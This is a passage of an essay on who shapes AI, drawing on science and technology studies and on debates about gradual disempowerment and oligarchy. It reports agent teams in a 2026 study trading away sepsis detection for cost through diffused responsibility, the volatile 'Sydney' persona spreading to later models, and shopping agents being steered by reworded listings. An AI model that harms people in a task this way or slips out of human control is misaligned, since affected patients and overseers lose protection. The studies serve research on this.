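SCOT's defenders reply that the method can cover excluded groups. Eduardo Aibar, whom Brey cites, argued that a historian can study the knowledge and goals of people whom designers ignored, and how these changed. That is true, but the historian still has to decide which excluded groups to look for.

Wiebe Bijker gave power a larger place in his later work. *Of Bicycles, Bakelites, and Bulbs* includes a history of fluorescent lighting in the United States, where General Electric and other lamp makers introduced an efficient new lamp in 1938. Electricity companies feared it would reduce their sales. In 1939 the two sides settled on a "high-intensity daylight" lamp, which they would promote for giving more light rather than for using less electricity. The customers who would pay for the electricity had no part in the agreement. Bijker also treated the difficulty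 of changing a design once it is settled as a form of power.

So SCOT can explain how powerful groups win, at least in a particular case. It is less successful at helping weaker groups. Bijker hoped that showing people how technology could have been different would encourage democratic control, but he admitted that stronger parties might use the same studies. Brey reports that Sheila Jasanoff found examples of this, and he knew of no convincing evidence that the studies generally helped weaker groups. A company accused of causing harm can also say that the evidence is open to several interpretations.

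### Who decides about AI

The strongest publicly available AI models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with others, mostly American and Chinese, some months behind. The hardware is concentrated too. In 2025 researchers at Epoch AI catalogued about 500 AI supercomputers and found that companies owned 80% of the computing power, up from 40% in 2019. Universities and governments owned most of the rest. The United States had about three quarters of the total and China 15%. These shares are approximate because the catalogue covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI computing power, but nothing suggests that the missing machines are mainly publicly owned. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones.

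A few individuals control some of these companies. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg held a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half at Google's parent company.

Everyone else mostly has influence. *The Technological Construction of Social Power* (Brey, 2007) distinguishes control, which lets someone determine what happens to other people, from influence, which only makes them more likely to act as one wishes. Users who cancel subscriptions have influence over a developer. An employer whose software rejects an applicant has control over her situation, though not over her behavior.

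Skilled workers have had more influence than users. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. In February 2025 it dropped that promise, which it could do without anyone else's agreement. The employees had changed what one company did for nearly seven years, but other contractors continued the work.

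Smaller states can do more than their size suggests if they control something scarce. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands has not allowed it to sell them to China. But the Dutch government acted under heavy American pressure, so this is weak evidence of independent power. Countries without such a company can still decide who is liable for an AI system's mistakes and what their own hospitals, schools and tax offices buy, but before a model arrives, they seldom have a say in how it will behave.

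Open-weight models partly change this because outsiders can retrain them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. Later that year Swiss universities released Apertus, a model they had trained themselves on a public supercomputer. Apertus was far less capable than the best commercial models, but anyone can inspect its training data and methods.

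The leading open-weight models are now Chinese and, going by Amodei's estimate of the American lead, rarely more than a year behind the best closed ones. That delay matters a great deal to someone defending a network against the newest hacking tools, though little to a town council that wants help with planning applications. The largest open models also need expensive servers, and their developers can stop releasing new models.

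### Does anyone steer?

This concentration is awkward for both sides of the dispute over gradual disempowerment. The claim that nobody steers AI is hard to maintain when identifiable people hold most of the votes in the companies that build it. If competition really removed all choice, it would not matter who those people were, yet the pauses of 2026 depended on particular executives. The concentration is just as awkward for anyone who takes comfort from SCOT. The bicycle could have developed differently because several groups had enough money, or bought enough bicycles, to matter to its makers. People who don't matter to AI companies in either way gain little from the fact that AI could also develop differently.

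Spreading the power more widely would not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose that five developers agree on a limit, that each independently has a 90% chance of keeping to it, and that one breach ruins the agreement. The chance that the agreement holds is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With 20 developers, it falls to about 12%. A law that binds them all removes much of this difficulty, but governments find it easier to inspect five companies than thousands of people running open-weight models. A world with many developers is therefore safer from a takeover by one of them but more exposed to the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

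### Rule by a few, or by nobody

When institutions stop needing most people, the result could be an oligarchy, in which a few leaders and owners direct the AI systems and rule everyone else, or general disempowerment, in which those leaders lose their influence too. Most people might find the difference hard to see, since 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes the oligarchic outcome as "the political disempowerment of almost all humans". The difference matters for prevention because an oligarch could in principle be persuaded, bribed or overthrown, whereas after general disempowerment nobody would hold power that they could return to others.

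In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that oligarchy is much more likely than the disempowerment of everyone if AI systems reliably do what their owners want. People would still own capital and receive its income when wages disappeared, although only a small fraction of people own much. He estimates that only dozens of people would run the leading companies and dominant states. They could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they would have good reason to cooperate because they would deal with one another repeatedly. He guesses that the disempowerment of everyone while AI still follows instructions is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

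Jan Kulveit answered in the comments that people can keep formal power after losing real power. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the monarch, who once had a large say in how taxes were collected and spent, now has almost none. Kulveit thinks the head of a large state or company often serves it more than controls it, and he expects an institution's AI systems to follow the institution's interests. If a government's systems obey the state in general, its human leaders may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems obey the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, which he expects both officials and citizens to resist.

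He adds that wealth does not protect people's judgement. He says, for example, that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no money can influence Elon Musk's opinions. Davidson replied that ideas which hurt Musk have probably reduced his power, and asked why leaders would not notice their systems drifting and correct them.

Another commenter pointed out a weakness in the comparison with kings. Charles I was beheaded, Parliament's supporters drove out James II, and later monarchs gave up their powers with those precedents in mind. That history resembles a violent takeover more than a gradual one.

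In a much quieter recent case, the board of OpenAI used its legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board's legal authority had given it very little actual power. But in both cases the power passed to other people, to Parliament in Britain and to employees and investors at OpenAI. Kulveit's examples show that a ruler can lose control of an institution, but not that everyone can.

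Competition among the rulers is a better reason to doubt that an oligarchy would last. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested in the same discussion that a leader might accept a deal that keeps him rich and powerful for a hundred years and then lets his AI do as it pleases. Each leader who accepted would gain an immediate advantage, and the others would have to do the same or lose their position. The co-author also noted that rivals who would all gain from cooperating can still fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

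The strength of this pressure would depend on how many rulers remain. Two or three might well reach a settlement. When Davidson tried to make the best case for general disempowerment, he imagined about 20 leading companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of firms adapting their models, and found the result more convincing than he had expected. An oligarchy is thus most stable when it has very few members and no serious rivals, which is also the worst form for everyone outside it.

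Almost everyone has a reason to prevent that. According to Qureshi's summary, Rose Hadshar, a researcher who studies concentrated power, told 80,000 Hours that the losers would include some of today's elites and people at AI companies that are not in the lead. She regards this as the strongest objection to her fears. She answers that people who have lost their economic importance are in a poor position to resist, and that confusion about what is true may keep others from noticing the danger.

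## Does it matter that AI can itself act?

The executives, employees and voters in these disputes over power are all people, as were the cyclists, machinists and farmers in the case studies. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička takes from the military historian Alex Roland the same metaphor of the open door that Lynn White used. On this view, people can choose twice, when they invent something and when they adopt it. This view is harder to apply to AI, because an AI system could help invent the next technology and could also decide whether a company adopts it.

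### A reply that accepts the case studies

Someone who fears gradual disempowerment can accept everything in the histories of the bicycle and the machine tool and still argue as follows:

1. Technologies take the form they do because groups interpret them, choose between versions of them and find uses for them.
2. Until now those groups have consisted of people, who had leverage because makers, employers and governments needed them.
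3. AI systems may come to do the interpreting, choosing and using.
4. Technology could then remain socially shaped while people drop out of the shaping.

This reply to science and technology studies (STS) does not rely on determinism. A purchasing department made up of AI agents might choose one design over another for reasons as accidental as any that settled the shape of the bicycle. The outcome could still have been different, but people would have had no part in deciding it.

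Kulveit and colleagues make a similar claim about culture. They argue that the printing press and the video camera changed how people made and spread ideas, but people remained "indispensable". They see AI as the first technology that could replace human thought in every cultural role. They also expect businesses to let AI choose staff, investments and suppliers.

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and defensive character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. According to the paper, other companies' models fall into Sydney-like behaviour after a few lines of prompting. This is good evidence that a machine's output can become part of culture and that other machines can reproduce it. But people did most of the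 spreading, because they found Sydney funny or alarming.

People have had leverage through property, courts and votes, not only because others needed them. The women whose photographs the "nudification" sites altered were neither customers nor employees of those sites, yet they got a ban because a parliament acted for them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that parliaments listen partly because states depend on their citizens. That may be right in the long run, but laws and property rights can long outlast the conditions that produced them, and a person who loses a job to an AI system does not immediately lose the vote.

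### Scallops and door-closers

STS researchers were already arguing in the 1980s about whether things can act. Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law developed actor-network theory, which describes a society as a network of people and things that affect one another. The theory uses the same vocabulary for both.

*Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986) follows three marine biologists who wanted to rebuild the scallop stock in St Brieuc Bay in Brittany. They had seen Japanese scallop farmers hang collectors in the sea, where larvae anchored and grew, safe from starfish and currents. Nobody knew whether the Breton species would anchor too. In the first experiment about a hundred larvae did, enough to convince other scientists at a meeting in Brest in November 1974. In later years the collectors stayed empty. The fishermen's representatives had supported the plan, but one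 Christmas Eve a crowd of fishermen dredged up the young scallops that the biologists were protecting on the sea floor.

Callon describes the two setbacks in the same terms. He writes that the larvae "refuse" to enter the collectors and that the scallops become "dissidents", as the fishermen do. He counts anchored larvae as a biologist would, but compares the count to an election in which a few larvae represent all the others and the biologists then speak for them. Under his rule of generalised symmetry, a sociologist should not change vocabulary when moving from people to nature. Proponents of SCOT had asked researchers to explain successful and failed machines in the same way, and Callon asked them to treat people and scallops in the same way too.

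Latour's best-known example is a door-closer. He first published the argument as Latour and Johnson (1988), in *Mixing Humans with Non-Humans*, and gave a fuller version as Latour (1992), in *Where Are the Missing Masses?*. He suggests working out what an object does by imagining what people would have to do without it. Without a door-closer, a building's managers would have to train every visitor to shut the door or pay a porter to do it. When they install a strong spring, they delegate the porter's task to it, but visitors then have to get through quickly or be hit on the nose. Only regular users learn to do this. Latour calls the demands an object makes on its users "prescription", and he thinks machines carry over "the selective attitudes of those who engineered them".

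The sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley (1992) attacked both pieces of work in *Epistemological chicken*, using a dilemma that Pickering (1993) sets out in *The Mangle of Practice*. A sociologist describing scallops can treat biologists' statements about them as the product of human debate, in which case the subject is still people. Or the sociologist can take the scallops' behaviour as a fact, in which case biologists are better qualified to describe it. Collins and Yearley concluded that sociologists should credit only people with agency. Latour and Callon (1992), in *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, summarise the charge against them as bringing back technical determinism. If a door-closer's own powers explain how visitors behave, then the machine is shaping society again, which is the idea STS had set out to refute.

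Latour and Callon rejected the dilemma. On Pickering's reading, they treat both people and things like characters in a text, who can appear, fade away and change places. Pickering admires this but thinks it turns attention from what machines do back to how people describe them. He prefers to follow scientists as they find out what a new machine will do, since they can't know in advance any more than a sociologist can. He also keeps one difference between people and things, which is that people act with intentions. They form a goal about a state of affairs that does not yet exist and try to bring it about, and he does not think that "quarks, microbes, and machine tools" do this.

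### A difference in degree or in kind?

In actor-network theory, AI differs from a door-closer only in degree. If door-closers and scallops already act, a program that books flights is one more actor in a society that never consisted of people alone. This is a fair warning against treating AI as the first machine to affect people's conduct. But the theory gives fishermen and scallops the same standing, so it cannot identify the point at which the fishermen stop mattering, and the disempowerment argument is about that point.

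Pickering's test is more useful here. An AI agent told to find a cheap flight to Lisbon will search several sites, drop a plan that fails and try another airport. A door-closer can't pursue a goal by different routes. Philosophers can debate whether the agent has intentions in the full sense, but it can buy a ticket either way. Like the door-closer, though, the agent serves a purpose that came from a person.

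The disempowerment argument depends more on what AI replaces than on what AI is. Latour notes that door-closers put thousands of porters out of work, but a person chose each door-closer and could remove it. He also imagines a car that won't start until he buckles up, and he is so annoyed that he has his mechanics disconnect the sensor. Earlier machines always left someone who could remove or disconnect them. AI could in time do the work of the porter, the manager who buys the door-closer and the mechanic who disconnects it. Each replacement alone would differ from earlier automation only in degree, since companies have always given tasks to machines. But if AI replaced everyone in the chain, the difference would be one of kind, because no one would be left who could disconnect anything.

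### What agents do with other people's money

Personal agents are the closest thing so far to software that interprets, chooses and uses technology for someone. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts its user connects, without waiting for a request. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half.

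These figures suggest that many people are willing to try delegation. They don't measure how much people delegate, because someone who has Muse draft emails counts the same as someone who lets it do the weekly shopping. Users can also disconnect their accounts, and the products are only a few months old.

In a 2025 experiment on how AI agents choose, Amine Allouah and colleagues put shopping agents built on several companies' models into a simulated online shop. The agents often bought a few products and ignored the rest, and a model update could drastically change which products they favoured. They were generally less likely to choose listings labelled "sponsored". A seller could raise its sales considerably by rewording a product description to suit the agents.

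In SCOT's terms, those sellers were starting to treat the agents as a relevant social group, one whose idea of a good product is worth designing for. A million shoppers with slightly different tastes will spend their money on many different kettles, but a million copies of one model might all buy the same one, so makers could have a stronger reason to please the model than to please any set of customers. Newer agents may choose better than those of 2025, but even an agent that chose well would stand between the maker and the customer, and the maker would hear complaints mainly about kettles the agent had already approved.

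Delegation to AI has gone further in software development than in shopping. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, including code for building the next models. But the amount of code it writes measures how much work it does, not how much authority it has. An engineer who asks for a feature, tests it and rejects two versions out of three is still in charge of a program she didn't type. She has less control if there are too many changes to read and she approves ones she doesn't understand. Executives can still decide whether a model takes part, as Anthropic's did with their 14-day wait.

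### When a team of agents settles what "working" means

The most detailed evidence on delegation comes from *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), which compared a single agent with a team of nine, one project manager and eight programmers, doing the same job on the same model. The first task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

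The instructions set two goals that no program could meet together. It had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. If the program treats n of the 100 patients in the test, the average cost in dollars is

(4,000n + 500(100 − n)) / 100 = 500 + 35n

The budget therefore covers 14 patients, but 28 of the 100 had sepsis, so a program that stayed within budget would miss at least half of them. Catching 27 of the 28 would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide for themselves which goal mattered more.

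The teams caught far fewer sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, 36 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models lost between 12 and 17. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from testing one agent or one task.

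Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Psychologists first studied it in human bystanders. Agents in teams kept to their assigned parts, and they were less likely than single agents to run the finished system on real data or to act on a problem they found. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams across all the models. The difference shrank to about 4 points once the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the whole system, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

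That analysis depends on another AI model, which read the transcripts and recorded these behaviours. The researchers told it how each run had ended, which could have biased its judgement, although it had to quote evidence for everything it recorded. On the recommender task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' agents might behave differently.

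Neither having the agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the project manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

This is fairly strong evidence that AI can do the interpreting. Pinch and Bijker argued that groups settle what counts as a working machine, and here the agents settled what counted as a working triage system. What they settled on depended on how the team was organised, not on what doctors or patients wanted. This also supports Kulveit and colleagues' claim that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions is not enough, because every agent was doing what its maker had trained it to do.

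People were still involved, however. The researchers wrote the impossible goals on purpose, knew which patients had sepsis, and improved the teams by reorganising them. A hospital that bought such a system could rank the two goals itself in one sentence. But the safety lead was also an AI agent, so the remedy restored responsibility inside the team without adding a person to it. A company could adopt the remedy and get safer software without coming any closer to having an employee who knows how that software works.

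### Who answers for an agent?

Software agents act for their owners, and the law treats them that way. An agent spends money from its owner's account, which the owner can close. Most American states have adopted a 1999 model law under which electronic agents can bind their owners to a contract even if no person knew of its terms. Owners who dislike the result have a reason to supervise the agent more closely or stop using it.

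When a passenger, Jake Moffatt, sued Air Canada over wrong advice from its website's chatbot, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion and ordered it to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

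The case also illustrates the danger of calling software an actor, since Air Canada tried to use that idea to avoid paying. Callon saw how useful it is to speak for something that can't answer back. "To speak for others is to first silence those in whose name we speak," he wrote of the biologists and their scallops. A manager who says that "the system" rejected an application similarly speaks for the software, and leaves out whoever bought it and set the threshold. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* criticizes debates centered on whether the models are intelligent, autonomous agents, and treats them instead as a technology through which people use what others have written and made.

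This advice is sound for finding the person to blame. But we can hold the owner responsible for an agent and still study the agent's behaviour as something the owner did not choose. An operator who set up the nine-agent team would be answerable for the missed sepsis cases without having decided to miss them. Callon's scallops are a reasonable model, because the biologists were responsible for their project and the larvae still did something nobody had planned.

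A company can also be fully liable for an agent's decisions while having little influence over them. If the agent's mistakes become rare and predictable, the company can insure against them as it does against burst pipes, and it then has less reason to check each choice. Similarly, property law keeps agents under human control only while ownership is limited to people, and Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems may come to "effectively own themselves".

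### Can AI take part in society without having grown up in it?

Harry Collins, who in 1992 wanted to reserve agency for people, has since become one of the most persistent critics of claims about AI. His argument rests on his early laboratory research, which he looks back on in the interview *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018). In the 1970s he found that no group of physicists had managed to build a new type of laser from published papers alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. He concluded that much of what experts know is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down, and that people acquire it through socialisation, by living or working in a community.

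Collins argued in his book *Artifictional Intelligence* that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, can't fully interpret anything, because interpretation draws on what a community takes for granted and machines lack socialisation (reviewed in Baum 2020, *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*). He has since conceded, in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins 2024), that language models handle language startlingly well and may keep up with changes in human knowledge by learning from the internet. But he argues that they have "no moral compass", because they produce fabrications as fluently as facts.

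*Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026) uses the Monty Hall puzzle to defend a related view, that the intelligence is in the humans. In the puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door to reveal no prize, and the contestant does better by switching to the third. The paper introduces a new variation, to which a panel of models and a panel of people responded very differently. It predicts that the models will soon match people, but only because people will have written about the variation by then. It also describes "overshadowing", in which a familiar answer is so dominant that a model repeats it even after a small change to the puzzle has made it absurd. If the doors were glass, for instance, a contestant who could see the prize behind her own door shouldn't switch, though a model might still tell her to.

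This is hard to sustain as a general claim about present systems. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and computers have checked many of the proofs. No one had written those proofs for a model to copy. A defender could say that the methods came from human mathematicians, but mathematicians also learned their methods from others.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable field for AI, though, because a proof checker that belongs to no community can confirm the answer. Collins's argument is stronger where only a community can tell a good answer from a bad one, for example when a manager has to judge whether a supplier's apology is sincere. Even there the boundary is uncertain, partly because of Collins's own work. He spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists without doing their physics. In a 2006 test, most of the physicists who compared his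 written answers with a fellow physicist's could not tell which were the sociologist's. Collins learned the language by talking to physicists, whereas models learn mainly from text, but agents that sit in on a company's meetings and read its messages are getting closer to learning as he did.

If Collins is right, we have reason to expect AI to choose badly on people's behalf, but not to expect that people will keep the choice. An employer doesn't need a fully socialised replacement for a worker, only one whose work is good enough to sell at a lower price. A hiring agent without a moral compass could still reject applicants.

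### Delegating a choice and losing it

The reply's weakest step is its conclusion that people no longer shape technology once AI interprets, chooses and uses it. People who delegate a choice can often take it back. A user can tell a Dot never to buy from a certain shop, and a hospital can rank safety above cost. The conclusion follows only if taking choices back has become impossible, or so difficult or expensive that nobody does it. Competition and the loss of skills could have that effect, but those are separate claims that need their own evidence.

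The evidence from 2026 suggests that people lose a choice most easily when they never made it explicit. The teams of agents decided how to weigh deaths against costs because their instructions left that open. Most instructions leave much open. For example, someone who asks for a good kettle at a fair price has not said what she thinks of the company that makes it.

A researcher could test the reply's conclusion on a product bought mostly by agents, such as office supplies. She would ask a random sample of users to choose from the same listings as their agents, without seeing their agents' picks. Where the choices differed, she would tell the users, let them change their instructions, and track the agents' purchases and the sellers' designs for a couple of years. If purchases moved towards the users' own choices and sellers followed, people would still be shaping the market through their agents.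 If purchases hardly moved, or if sellers kept designing for the agents whatever the users asked for, the conclusion would be right for that market. She would also need a comparison group of shoppers without agents, because an agent's daily recommendations may change what its user wants.

Shoppers are the easier case because the agent works for them. An employer's hiring agent affects applicants, who can't give it instructions. The important question there would be whether the employer can comply when a court or regulator orders it to change how the agent selects people. If the agent's selections change within weeks, somebody can still act on an objection. If the employer replies that nobody on its staff knows how to make the change, or that it can't fill its vacancies without the agent as it stands, the applicants no longer have a part in shaping the technology, and the employer may not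 either.
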